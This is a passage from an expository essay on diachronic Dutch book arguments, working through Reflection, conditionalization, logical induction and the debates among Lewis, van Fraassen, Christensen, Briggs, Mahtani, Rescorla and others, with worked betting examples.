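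Conitzer then constructed a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists. In his version Beauty always wakes on both days, again without remembering the first. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday the bookmaker sells her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin selects grey. She buys it because its expected payout is 21. In every white or black room, but never in a grey one, he offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin selected the opposite colour.

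Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three possibilities remain: it is Monday and tomorrow's room will be grey, it is Monday and tomorrow's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and yesterday's room was black. Conitzer assumes that halfers and thirders will both assign ⅓ to each, so her credence in "opposite" is ⅔. A causal decision theorist values the bet at ⅔ × 33 = 22, so she refuses to pay 24 for it.

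An evidential decision theorist reasons that white and black rooms are perfectly symmetrical, so if she buys here she would also buy in a black room. In the "opposite" cases she would then buy twice and gain 18. In the grey case she would buy once and lose 24. Her expected gain is

⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4,

so she accepts. If the second coin selected grey, she has paid 44 in total and receives 42. If it selected "opposite", she has paid 68 and receives 66. Either way she loses 2. Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of cases. From a white room, she counts the black rooms in which the bet would win and leaves out the history with a black room followed by a grey one, in which it would lose, because her white walls have already ruled that history out.

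The bookmaker sees only the colours that Beauty sees, so he has no informational advantage. Her credences of ⅓ are not in dispute, so if the loss shows a fault in her, the fault is in how she gets from credences to choices. Requiring equal information rules out cases in which the bookmaker wins because he knows more, but it does not settle which part of the agent is at fault. Even with equal information, a loss does not always show that the agent is at fault at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some agents who seem reasonable still fail Hitchcock's test, such as a person who has taken a drug that she expects to distort her judgement.

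### Bookmakers with limited time

A bookmaker can also have the same evidence as the agent but infer more from it. The encyclopedia describes someone who knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but not which, and has credence ½ in it. If it is a logical truth, a bookmaker who has found the proof can exploit her as he could anyone who underprices a tautology. But his book depends on a calculation she may not have had time to do. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that rationality requires people to remove every such inconsistency, since the task would be hopeless for most people.

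One response is to count only the losses that a bookmaker with limited computing power could inflict. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues did this in 2016 in their theory of logical induction. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy 2026), which applies related ideas to language models, summarises the theory as defining rational credence by whether polynomial-time traders can exploit it. A procedure runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of efficient computation, if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

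In logical induction, an agent publishes prices for mathematical statements each day, while a separate process slowly proves some of them. A bookmaker is any efficiently computable strategy for trading at those prices. The agent satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such strategy can make an unbounded profit while risking only a bounded amount.

This criterion applies even if the agent never announces a rule, because it covers every efficient strategy, including the one that happens to suit her habits. Suppose the football agent marks down good news by 0.1 every week forever. A bookmaker using the strategy that suits this habit gains 0.05 a week, or 2.60 a year, and the total grows without limit, so she fails the criterion.

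But suppose she does this for five years and then stops. The strategy has made 13 and will make no more, so this lapse does not violate the criterion. The same would be true after fifty years, because the profit from any finite number of days is finite. An agent can therefore satisfy the criterion and still be incoherent on any given date, with a sure loss available to anyone who spots the error. She can even be incoherent every day, as long as no single efficient strategy can find enough of her errors to profit from them without limit. For the same reason, no finite record can prove that she violates the criterion. Vovk's proposition led to a similar conclusion about conditionalization, but there the obstacle was information missing from the record rather than the record's finite length.

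Such an agent need not conditionalize. Many of her credences change because she has calculated for longer, and there may be no new evidence E to conditionalize on. Vovk likewise allows that his forecaster might keep processing old information and arrive at new probabilities for the same events. Abram Demski has defended this view of logical induction in forum posts on radical probabilism, Jeffrey's name for the doctrine that people never learn anything for certain. However, the criterion is a weak guide to any particular change of mind, because it constrains the agent's whole future but places almost no limit on what she should believe tomorrow.

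To find every incoherence at a single time, a bookmaker must be able to check whether any given set of credences is coherent. With 50 unrelated propositions, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations of true and false, which is more than a thousand trillion. Credences in those propositions and their compounds are coherent if some assignment of probabilities to these combinations reproduces them all. Dragonevskiy restates a result, going back to work from 1988 and 1991, that checking this is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is efficient in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

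Small groups of propositions are much easier to check. There are 19,600 ways to choose three propositions out of 50, and each group has at most eight combinations of true and false, so a computer can check them all quickly. Dragonevskiy shows that checking every group of a given fixed size takes polynomial time, and that a bookmaker limited to groups of that size can exploit an agent exactly when her credences within at least one group are incoherent.

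A bookmaker who checks only small groups of credences can miss a large error. Suppose that at most one of three teams can win the league, and an agent has credence 0.5 in each. Any two of these credences are coherent because they add up to 1, so a bookmaker who checks two at a time finds nothing to exploit. A bookmaker who checks all three can sell her a bet on each team for a total of 1.50 and pay out at most 1. With eleven teams and a credence of 0.1 in each, a bookmaker who checks ten at a time still finds nothing, although the eleven credences add up to 1.1.

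Dragonevskiy concludes that any agent with limited computing power, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some group size. This goes a little further than the theorem, which concerns how hard it is to check an arbitrary set of credences. An agent who kept an explicit list of possibilities and read all her credences off it would be coherent without checking anything. But each unrelated proposition she added would double the list, so she could do this for only a small part of what she has opinions about.

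## Reasonable agents against whom a book can be made

If a person expects to be drunk or forgetful later, it seems sensible for her not to rely now on the opinions she will have then. Yet a bookmaker can exploit this distrust with the same kind of bets Lewis used against people who plan to violate conditionalization. Either the distrust is irrational, or a sure loss over time does not always show that someone is irrational.

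### Reflection and its Dutch book

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which rules out such distrust. It requires a person's present credence in H, given that her future credence in H will be q, to be q as well:

P(H given that her later credence in H is q) = q.

The principle applies to every value of q that she gives positive credence to reaching. Someone who obeys it treats her future self as an expert. Briggs (2009) notes in *Distorted Reflection* that her present credence must therefore equal the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This is called the martingale property. If the football agent expects to move to 0.6 if the striker is fit and to 0.3 if he is not, and gives each case a credence of 0.5, her credence in a home win should now be 0.45.

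Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes Delia, who violates Reflection. Early in the evening, Delia has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She suspects that she will get drunk, and she has credence 0.2 that by ten o'clock her credence that kebabs are healthy will be 0.9. She does not regard her drunken opinion as evidence about kebabs, so her credence that they are healthy, given that she will have credence 0.9 at ten, is still 0.7. Reflection requires it to be 0.9.

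The bookmaker makes two bets with her at the start of the evening, and makes a third at ten o'clock only if her credence has reached 0.9 by then.

| | Credence reaches 0.9, kebabs healthy | Credence reaches 0.9, kebabs unhealthy | Credence does not reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: side bet that pays 0.20 if her credence reaches 0.9, bought for 0.04 | +0.16 | +0.16 | −0.04 |
| Early: bet on "healthy", conditional on her credence reaching 0.9, sold for 0.70 | −0.30 | +0.70 | 0 |
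| Ten o'clock: bet on "healthy", bought for 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.90 | no bet |
| Total | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Delia considers each bet fair when the bookmaker offers it, and she loses 0.04 whatever happens. Van Fraassen concluded from such books that people's credences should conform to Reflection.

### The drug and the forgotten dinner

Most philosophers find that conclusion hard to accept because of cases like one David Christensen published in 1991. A drug called LSQ gives everyone who takes it a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a woman is certain that she will take LSQ before tomorrow. Reflection requires her to have credence 0.99 today that she can fly, but taking a drug is no evidence about whether she can fly, so her credence should stay at, say, 0.001. A bookmaker can buy from her, for 0.001 today, a ticket that pays 1 if she can fly, and sell it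 back to her for 0.99 tomorrow. She loses 0.989. She would do better to conditionalize on whatever she learns in the meantime, but she knows that the drug will prevent it, and her credence today looks like the only sensible one.

William Talbott's example, also from 1991, uses ordinary forgetting instead of a drug. A man eating spaghetti for dinner expects to forget later what he ate. He will remember only that he has spaghetti on 10 per cent of evenings, so his credence that he had it tonight will be 0.10. Reflection requires his credence to be 0.10 now, while he is eating it. If he is instead nearly certain that he is eating spaghetti, a bookmaker can sell him a ticket on spaghetti for close to 1 tonight and buy it back for 0.10 when he has forgotten.

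A bookmaker can exploit even an agent whose memory works perfectly, as in a case that Frank Arntzenius devised in 2003. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. She is now on the mountain path and can see that she is. When she arrives she will remember the mountains correctly, but she would have had the same memories after a sea voyage, so her credence that she came through the mountains will drop from 1 to ½. The bookmaker can make 0.50 from this drop, although ½ seems a reasonable credence on arrival.

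Accepting these losses as harmless creates a problem for Lewis's argument, which relies on the same kind of loss. Mahtani shows how close the two arguments are with the example of Fred, a science student. Fred's credence in an exciting hypothesis is 0.7 given that an experiment has result E, and his credence in E is 0.2. If he learns E, he will get carried away and adopt a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis. The bookmaker can use Delia's three bets against Fred at the same prices, with "E is true" in place of "her credence reaches 0.9", and Fred also loses 0.04 whatever happens. Anyone who cites this loss as proof that Fred is irrational has to explain why it does not prove the same about Delia.

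Christensen rejected diachronic Dutch book arguments altogether, comparing one person's earlier and later credences to the credences of two different people. At the other extreme, Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* argues that a less dogmatic reading of these arguments gives reflection principles a sound foundation, and adds a separate argument from the accuracy of credences. Between these positions are several attempts to keep Lewis's argument but reject van Fraassen's.

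### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs begins by asking when Reflection is a good rule. If the agent is certain that she will conditionalize and that whatever she learns will be true, Reflection follows from the axioms of probability. (The derivation also assumes that her possible lessons form a partition and that she knows her present credences.) If she is not certain of this, she has to correct for the error she expects:

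P(H given that her later credence in H is q) = q − D,

where D is the amount by which she expects q to exceed the credence that her evidence would support. For Delia, D is 0.2.

The correction can be partial. In an example from Patrick Maher, a woman is 90 per cent certain that her friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin has landed. Persi is so eloquent that if he reports heads, she will become certain of heads, whether he knows or is guessing. By her present credences, a report of heads has a 0.95 probability of being right, because a guess is right half the time. D is therefore 0.05, and her credence in heads, given that she will become certain of it, should be 0.95.

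Briggs acknowledges that this formula is true of any agent whose credences obey the axioms, so it cannot show where van Fraassen's argument goes wrong. To show that, Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. A man who believes both that it is raining and that it is not raining is incoherent, because his beliefs cannot both be true. A man who believes that *he has* this pair of beliefs may be wrong about himself or may have good evidence of his own confusion, but what he believes could be true. Briggs calls him self-doubting and sees nothing necessarily wrong with that.

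To apply the distinction to bets, Briggs takes the bets that an agent's actual credences lead her to accept and works out how they would turn out in other possible worlds, including those where she has different credences and would not have accepted them. If the bets lose money in all these worlds, they reveal incoherence. If they lose only in the worlds where her credences would lead her to accept them, they are still a Dutch book, but may reveal only self-doubt.

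Suppose Delia stays sober and her credence remains at 0.7, so that she makes only the first two bets. Those bets would pay her 0.16 + 0.70 = 0.86 in a world where she gets drunk, her credence rises to 0.9 and kebabs are unhealthy, so by Briggs's test she is self-doubting. She ought to conditionalize, and she will have failed to if she changes her mind because she is drunk, but at the start of the evening she only suspects that this will happen. Fred, by contrast, makes all three bets if he learns E, and they lose 0.04 in every world where E is true. Briggs follows Lewis in assuming that Fred cannot be mistaken about his evidence, and therefore leaves out the worlds where E is false.

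Mahtani had objected to this last step in *Diachronic Dutch Books* (2012). She adds to the dinner case that the man, who only suspects he will forget, will later know his credence in spaghetti, perhaps by noticing how he responds to a bet. That credence is then part of his evidence. Briggs's test holds evidence fixed, so it leaves out every world in which his later credence is different. He loses in all the remaining worlds, so the test classes him as incoherent. But if he was merely self-doubting before, it is hard to see how knowing his own mind better could make him incoherent.

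Briggs replied, in correspondence that Mahtani reports, by accepting the result: a coherent agent must be certain that she will conditionalize, and doing so by luck is not enough. Mahtani thinks this requirement is too strict. Someone watching a game of chess might learn from a master that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. She works quickly through the possible moves and correctly identifies the player, but she is not quite certain that she has made no mistake. For all she knows, she has failed to conditionalize on what the master said, yet calling her incoherent seems unreasonable. The test was also meant to separate people who fail to conditionalize from people who only suspect that they might, and the reply gives up much of that purpose.

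Briggs also cannot stop holding evidence fixed, because the test would then clear Fred as well as Delia. In a world where E is false and Fred's hypothesis is true, the bookmaker would refund the conditional bet. Fred would lose 0.04 on the side bet and win 0.10 on the third, finishing 0.06 ahead.

### Changing what the words mean

Van Fraassen's bets are partly about the agent's own credences, and Mahtani notices that such bets can guarantee a loss even at a single time. In Mahtani's example, Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but only credence 0.8 that her credence is 0.75. A bookmaker who knows this can buy a bet on the second proposition from her for 0.80. Because her credence is in fact 0.75, she has to pay him 1 and is guaranteed to lose 0.20. Mahtani thinks that Charlotte may still be coherent, since coherence does not require people to be certain of every truth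 about themselves. Uchii, by contrast, used bets of this kind in 1973 to argue that people should be certain of their own credences.

Mahtani adapts the definition of inconsistency from logic, where a set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. Her bookmaker sees the agent's credences and the logical form of each sentence, but does not know what words such as "whale" or "credence" mean. The agent is incoherent if some set of bets she considers fair would lose her money under every interpretation. Someone with credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that they are not all mammals loses 0.10 whatever "whale" means. Charlotte does not lose under every interpretation. If "credence" meant half of what it does now, the sentence about her credence would be false and she would keep the 0.80.

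Delia escapes in the same way. The bookmaker makes the ten o'clock bet if he sees 0.9 next to "kebabs are healthy" in his list of her credences. But the earlier conditional bet stands only if the sentence "Delia's credence at ten is 0.9" is true. Under some interpretations that sentence is false, so he refunds the earlier bet while the later one stands. If the sentence "kebabs are healthy" is then true, she ends up 0.06 ahead.

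Mahtani holds that Fred has no such escape because, whatever E means, all three bets stand if it is true, and he has only the losing side bet if it is false. But this seems to assume that Fred becomes certain of E only under interpretations that make it true. If he could be certain of a sentence that some interpretation makes false, the third bet would stand without the second, and he could finish 0.06 ahead, as Delia did.

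Rescorla rejects the approach altogether in a note in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. He says that people bet on propositions, not on strings of words that could mean anything. If a sentence had a different meaning, a bet on it would be a different bet, and its payoff would be irrelevant to whether Delia's actual bets guarantee her a loss.

Even if Mahtani's account succeeds, it does not settle whether people ought to conditionalize. If conditionalization applies to every change of credence, a man who was certain at dinner that he was eating spaghetti, and has since learned nothing relevant, should still be certain of it a year later. Ordinary forgetting would then be incoherent. Mahtani considers an amended rule, which covers only what a person should believe if she gains E *and loses none of her earlier evidence*. The man who forgets his dinner does not violate this rule, because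 he has lost some evidence. A bookmaker can still plan a book against him if the bookmaker is allowed to know what the man will believe after gaining some evidence and forgetting some, but not if he is allowed to know only what the man would believe after gaining evidence and forgetting nothing.

### Bookmakers who misread the agent

Rescorla has a different objection to van Fraassen's book, which is that it guarantees a loss only if the bookmaker cannot misread Delia. At ten o'clock, he must know whether her credence is 0.9. If it is 0.9 but he thinks it is still 0.7, he does not offer the third bet. She then has only the two early bets, and she makes 0.86 if kebabs are unhealthy.

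Van Fraassen could answer that Delia surely knows her own credences and that it is only fair to let the bookmaker know them too. Rescorla denies that people have such knowledge. A defence lawyer may be confident deep down that his client is guilty and yet convince himself that he has no such confidence. Nor can anyone tell a credence of 0.9 from one that differs only in the fourteenth decimal place.

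The objection would prove too much if it also defeated Lewis's argument, because Lewis's bookmaker and agent both learn the truth about E. Suppose the club mistakenly announces that the injured striker is fit, and both the agent in the football example and the bookmaker believe it. She loses 0.05 on the side bet and gets a refund on the conditional bet. But on Saturday she also sells a plain bet on a home win for 0.50, so if the team fails to win, she finishes 0.45 ahead.

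Rescorla repairs Lewis's book by making Saturday's bet conditional on the striker being fit, like Friday's. If she is certain that he is fit, her fair price for the conditional bet is the same as for the plain one, 0.50. If she has become certain that he is not fit, the bookmaker makes the same offer, and she has no objection because she expects a refund. The two conditional bets either both stand or both lapse, whatever anyone believes, and she loses 0.05 in every case. Rescorla also proves that, in this wider range of situations, no bookmaker can guarantee a loss to conditionalizers whose credences obey the axioms, even if they violate Reflection.

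In Lewis's original setting, some people who violate Reflection cannot conditionalize. Suppose Delia could learn that her credence at ten o'clock is 0.9. Conditionalizing on this would leave her credence at 0.7, which would make what she had learned false, and Lewis allows people to learn only truths. She must therefore break conditionalization, and this lets a bookmaker exploit her with van Fraassen's bets. If she can be mistaken about her own credence, she can conditionalize by becoming certain that it is 0.9 while it is actually 0.7. She then turns down the third bet when the bookmaker offers it at 0.90.

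This result does not cover everyone in the counterexamples. The woman who will take LSQ will not conditionalize, so the theorem about conditionalizers does not apply to her, and a bookmaker who knows what the drug does can still plan to exploit her. Rescorla also acknowledges that his learning situations exclude memory loss, which leaves out the spaghetti dinner. He has shown that distrust of one's future credences does not by itself create a sure loss.

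Rescorla also considers an agent who has perfect access to her own credences and recognises no possibility of error about them. Van Fraassen's book apparently does lose her money in every outcome she regards as possible. This does not worry Rescorla, because no such person exists. But someone who could read her own credences perfectly would have as much reason as anyone else to distrust the credences LSQ will give her, so it still seems a mistake to conclude from the book that she is irrational. Van Fraassen's 2023 reply, *Reflection and conditionalization*, describes Rescorla as working with a weakened concept of sure loss and weakened conditions on how well agents know their own minds.

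### When the possible lessons overlap

A bookmaker can exploit even a person who expects to reason perfectly and forget nothing, if two of the things she might learn could be true together. In Gallow's example, a participant in a psychology experiment waits outside a room containing an object. She has credence ⅓ in each of three possibilities: that it is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. Inside, she will either see the object's colour or feel its shape, but not both. A truthful friend who has just been in the room tells her that she will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere.

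Conditionalizing raises her credence in a green sphere to ½ whether she learns that the object is green, which rules out the blue sphere, or that it is a sphere, which rules out the cube. The bookmaker can therefore buy a bet on "green sphere" from her for ⅓ before she goes in and sell her the same bet for ½ when she comes out. She loses ⅙ whatever the object is, and he does not need to know which of the two things she learned.

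Raising her credence to ½ in advance does not help, because if she divides the rest equally between the other two objects, conditionalizing will take her to ⅔ whichever thing she learns. If she starts at ⅔, it will take her to ⅘. Gallow uses this regress to illustrate Matthias Hild's argument that conditionalization and Reflection can conflict.

She can avoid the Dutch book by considering what else she might have learned. Suppose she thinks that if the object is a green sphere, she is equally likely to learn its colour or its shape, and that if it is a green cube, she is certain to learn that it is green. The probability that it is a green sphere and she learns "green" is then ⅙, and the corresponding probability for the cube is ⅓. These add up to ½, so her credence in a green sphere after learning "green" should be ⅙ divided by ½, which is ⅓. The same calculation gives ⅓ if she learns "sphere".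 Her credence does not change, so the bookmaker cannot profit. The same reasoning solves the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host's choice of which door to open is itself informative.

She should reason like this if she learns that she has learned "green" as well as that the object is green. Conditionalizing on this fuller evidence would be safe, because her possible lessons would then form a partition. But Gallow denies that people always learn what their evidence is. He uses Timothy Williamson's example of a brief glimpse of a distant clock with no markings. Suppose the observer learns only that the hand lies within a certain range. She also knows that her eyesight is not good enough to rule out every position just past the hand's actual one. So if the hand were at the very end of the range, she would not have learned that it goes no further. If she knew exactly what she had learned,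 she could therefore infer that the hand is not at the end of the range. But then she would have learned more about the hand than the range, contrary to the assumption.

Gallow's point is about what makes a response to evidence correct. Suppose the friend had said instead that the participant would learn the colour. She could then learn "green" or "blue", exactly one of which is true, and by Lewis's argument her credence in a green sphere should rise to ½ if she learns "green". If the friend had said that she would learn the shape, that credence should rise to ½ if she learns "sphere". If the right response depends only on her earlier credences and what she actually learns, she should respond in the same ways when the friend says "green or a sphere", even though the bookmaker exploits those responses.

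Hild, Aaron Bronfman and Miriam Schoenfield restrict conditionalization to cases in which the propositions a person might learn form a partition. On their view, the participant should not simply conditionalize on "green", and she can avoid the loss. Those who think she should conditionalize on "green" anyway must accept, as Christensen does, that a bookmaker can exploit a perfectly rational person. Gallow does not choose between these views, but he argues that on either one, Lewis's argument cannot support conditionalization as a rule for all evidence.

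### Agents who cannot tell what their evidence is

Such overlaps are common on one view of perception. In *Externalism and exploitability*, Das (2022) discusses evidence externalism, the view that a person's evidence can entail substantial facts about the world outside her. An externalist can hold that when someone sees a striker training, her evidence includes the fact that he is training, even though a convincing lookalike would have seemed the same to her.

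Suppose the football agent knows that she is about to see either the striker or his identical twin on the training pitch, and has credence 0.8 that it will be the striker. If she sees the striker, her evidence on the externalist view includes that fact, and she becomes certain of it by conditionalizing. If she sees the twin, her evidence is only that she sees someone who looks like the striker. She expected that anyway, so her credence stays at 0.8. She cannot tell that she is seeing the twin, because for all she knows she is looking at the striker.

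Before she looks, she sells the bookmaker a ticket for 0.64 that pays 0.80 if the man is the striker. Afterwards, the bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays 1 if the man is the striker, at whatever price she then thinks fair. If the man is the striker, she pays out 0.80 on the first ticket and breaks even on the second, which costs her 1. If the man is the twin, she keeps the 0.64 but pays 0.80 for the second ticket, which pays nothing. She loses 0.16 either way, although she has conditionalized on exactly the evidence the externalist says she has.

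Those who reject externalism will say that she learns the same thing in both cases, namely how the man looks. Her credence should then stay at 0.8 whoever he is, and the bookmaker gains nothing. So whether she can conditionalize without exposing herself to a sure loss depends on what counts as her evidence, which is a disputed question about perception. Das concludes that the tension with externalism casts doubt on using diachronic Dutch books to justify plans for updating.

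Zendejas Medina (2023) observes in *Just as Planned* that a well-known argument for conditionalization by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, which appeals to the accuracy of credences rather than to betting, seems to imply, like Lewis's, that nobody can rationally be uncertain of what her evidence is. Externalists think that people are often reasonably uncertain of this, so it seems that they must either give up that view or reject both arguments.

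## What a sure loss is evidence of

The man who will forget his spaghetti dinner is certain to lose money to a well-informed bookmaker, yet he seems reasonable. The football agent who plans to mark down good news about the striker is certain to lose money too. Anyone who thinks that she is irrational and he is not needs an argument that leads from her loss to a fault in her. The usual argument has four premises:

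1. The agent has an updating rule that differs from conditionalization.
2. If she trades at her fair prices, this rule allows a bookmaker to guarantee her a loss.
3. Openness to a guaranteed loss is a defect.
4. The defect lies in her beliefs, including her plans for revising them, and not in her desires or her way of making decisions.

A diachronic Dutch book argument is meant to show that an agent whose rule for updating her beliefs exposes her to a sure loss has irrational beliefs. The argument does not apply to people who have no such rule, and it assumes that the agent accepts every fair bet as it comes, though she might refuse. But most of the dispute is about why being open to a loss should count as a defect. On a practical reading, the loss itself is the fault, while on a symptom reading, it reveals a fault she would have even if nobody ever offered her a bet.

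### The loss as the fault

On the practical reading, a deviant updating rule is a bad idea because other people can exploit it. An obvious objection is that few people are in a position to do so. Christensen (1996) reports that critics have pointed out that no clever bookmakers know their degrees of belief and can compel them to bet. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* quotes Lewis conceding the same point: "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around".

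The agent's rule would also give her a certain gain of 0.05 if a careless bookmaker took the other side of all three trades in the striker example. Hajek calls this a "Czech book". If a possible sure loss is a reason to conditionalize, a possible sure gain looks like an equally good reason not to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hajek's solution is to suppose that agents accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. Conditionalizers can then make sure gains too, for instance by paying 0.90 for a ticket that is certain to return 1, but only the agent with the deviant rule can be certain to lose.

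### Refusing to bet

The bookmaker also needs the agent's cooperation. Two bets may each be fair but not fair as a package, for example if together they would leave a man without his bus fare. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, shows that a diachronic book hardly depends on the agent accepting such packages, because the bookmaker can merge the early bets into one. In the striker example, he could sell the agent a single ticket on Friday for 0.65, which is its expected return by her credences. The ticket returns 1.10 if the striker is fit and the home team wins, 0.10 if the striker is fit and the team does not win, and 0.60 if the striker is not fit.

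On Saturday, if the striker is fit, she can keep this ticket, which has an expected return of 0.60 by her new credence of 0.5. Or she can sell the bookmaker a plain bet on a home win for 0.50, which leaves her with 0.60 for certain. She is indifferent between these even if she considers all her bets together, so an extra penny is enough to make her sell. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* accordingly notes that the package objection does not seem to arise for conditionalization, although it remains a problem for arguments about credences at a single time.

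Maher's own objection is that she will foresee the Saturday trade. Isaac Levi had made the same point in 1987. On Friday she can work out that she will lose 0.05 whatever happens if she buys the first ticket, and nothing if she stays at home, so she stays at home without any change in her credences. Maher compares her to someone who has credence ½ in rain but refuses an even-money bet on it because he would have to pay tax on his winnings and could not deduct his losses.

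Skyrms replied that buying nothing on Friday does not protect her from an expected loss. If the striker is fit, the bookmaker can still offer on Saturday to buy a plain bet on a home win from her for 0.50, and she will accept because she will think the price is fair. By her Friday credences, the prospect of that sale has an expected value of −0.05, which is exactly what she loses by accepting Friday's bets.

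If the bookmaker improves each price by 0.01, she loses 0.03 on average by accepting Friday's two bets and 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 on average by refusing them. She now prefers the sure loss, although she can see exactly how it will happen.

This assumes that the bookmaker will come back. Maher had argued that an agent who is unsure of this is only taking a risk, and that taking risks is not irrational, just as it is not irrational to walk past a neighbour's house even though the neighbour could shoot you. Skyrms answers by giving the bookmaker a motive to return. Suppose the bookmaker has the same credences as the agent on Friday and conditionalizes. If the striker is fit, the bookmaker values a bet on a home win at 0.60 and can buy it from her for 0.50, so he will want to return whether or not she bought anything on Friday.

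However, the same reply works against Delia, who thinks she may get drunk and become too confident that kebabs are healthy. If she refuses the early bets, the bookmaker can still wait until ten o'clock and charge her 0.90 for a ticket that she now values at 0.70. Her credence that this will happen is 0.2, so she expects to lose 0.04, the same amount as before. She can't avoid this expected loss by foreseeing it either, and it is hard to blame her for that.

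The football agent chose her rule, whereas Delia cannot decide at the start of the evening how the drink will affect her. Skyrms models the agent's choice as the first move in a game. Her expected payoff is zero if she chooses to conditionalize and negative if she chooses any other rule. On the practical reading, then, her mistake is to choose a rule with an expected loss when she could choose one without.

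The philosopher Igor Douven has defended one group of people who choose other rules, those who give extra credence to whichever hypothesis best explains what they have learned. Where conditionalization would take their credence to 0.6, they might go to 0.7. Van Fraassen argued that this exposes them to a Dutch book. In *Inference to the Best Explanation Made Coherent* (1999), Douven replied that we should assess a rule for changing beliefs together with the decision rules that accompany it, and that with suitable decision rules such a person can avoid the Dutch book.

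Lewis's theorem implies that she can do so only if she sometimes refuses a bet that is fair by her credences at the time. Douven's claim is therefore compatible with the theorem, but not with the premise that her credences are the prices at which she will bet. One may wonder what the extra 0.1 is for if she will not act on it. She could reply that credences have other uses, such as helping her decide which hypothesis to test next.

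Maher also proves a result that supports the practical reading and doesn't involve bookmakers. Suppose the striker is fit on Saturday and a friend innocently offers the football agent a ticket on a home win for 0.55. By her Friday credences, the ticket is then worth 0.60, so she should buy it. Under her plan, she will value it at 0.50 and turn it down. She can foresee on Friday that her rule will lead her into choices like this, whoever makes the offers.

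Maher proves that, other things being equal, a person can always maximize her expected utility without violating conditionalization. This requires, among other conditions, that how she revises her credences affects her only through her later choices, and that violating conditionalization would not teach her anything she could not learn otherwise. He gives an example of each condition failing. In the first, a superior being gives eternal bliss only to people who are certain that pigs can fly, and a drug produces this certainty. In the second, a woman may bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She can first ask Persi, the magician who always convinces her. If his reports are right 90 per cent of the time, she can expect to make 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 by listening to him and then betting. If she does not listen, she will not bet. Maher concludes that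 it is rational to take the drug and to listen to Persi, although both lead her to violate conditionalization. Skyrms agrees that rationality does not require people to be coherent no matter what they would lose by it.

### The loss as a symptom

Ramsey's remarks about the bettor whose choices depend on how someone presents the options suggest that the money is unimportant. On this reading, which Skyrms shares, the bookmaker is a dramatic device that makes an inconsistency visible, so it doesn't matter whether bookmakers are rare or whether the person would refuse to deal with them. Armendt calls the inconsistency "divided-mind" because the person gives the same option two values.

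The claim that the defect lies in the agent's beliefs still needs an argument. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* defends it for the probability axioms by imagining a twin. For any agent with incoherent credences, perhaps one who hates gambling and has never made a bet, there could be a twin with exactly the same credences who cares only about the money from each transaction, always maximizes expected utility and meets a bookmaker. The twin makes a sure and avoidable loss. Her desires are odd but not irrational, and her way of choosing is not at fault, so the fault must be in her beliefs. Since the gambling-hater has the same beliefs, they are irrational in her as well.

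The twin has to ignore her total winnings, so it is less clear that a negative total means she has failed by her own standards. The version for updating does not have this problem. The football agent makes her Saturday trade even if she considers everything she has won and lost, so her twin can care about the total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different difficulty for a similar argument by Christensen. He argues that incoherent beliefs are defective in "simple agents", who care only about money, and infers that such beliefs are defective in everyone. But a simple agent's beliefs and preferences together lead her to a loss, so the argument does not show that the beliefs would be defective in someone with different preferences.

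In the updating case, it is also less obvious that the agent gives one option two values. According to the encyclopedia, the clash between a current price (here 0.60) and a planned one (here 0.50) is "a kind of inconsistency". But the clash is described there as resembling an ordinary contradiction less than a violation of the axioms does, because on Friday the agent does not yet have the price of 0.50.

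Whether 0.50 already counts as the football agent's own valuation depends on whether she endorses it. If she adopted her rule because she thinks 0.5 is the right credence to have once the striker is fit, then on Friday she has two opinions about what his fitness would show. Delia predicts that she may have a credence of 0.9 at ten o'clock, but she does not accept it as a good estimate, so she has only one opinion about kebabs. The same three trades can exploit both women, but only the football agent's loss is evidence that she holds conflicting opinions.

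### A couple with a joint bank account

Christensen's *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991) includes a case meant to show that sure losses spread over time are not evidence of anything. Easwaran and Stern quote the case in full in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. Christensen is shopping with his wife. His credence in rain is 0.25 and hers is 0.5. A bookmaker bets on rain with him and then against rain with her, offering each of them odds they think are fair.

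| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen (credence 0.25) | −3 | +1 |
| His wife (credence 0.5) | +2 | −2 |
| Joint account | −1 | −1 |

The couple lose 1 whatever the weather, but neither is irrational, since two reasonable people can disagree about rain. Christensen thinks one person's credences can likewise differ between Friday and Saturday without irrationality, and that the bookmaker's profit shows only that they do differ.

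The comparison may undermine more than Christensen intends. *Should we agree?* (2022) points out that the axioms require a person to have the same credence in any two logically equivalent propositions, and that the betting argument for this has the same structure as a betting argument for agreement between two people. If the fact that the couple have done nothing irrational undermined every argument of this form, it would also undermine the argument for coherence at a single time, which Christensen accepts. He therefore has to hold that this kind of consistency is required within a single set of beliefs but not between separate sets. That leaves the question of whether a person's beliefs on two days are one set or two.

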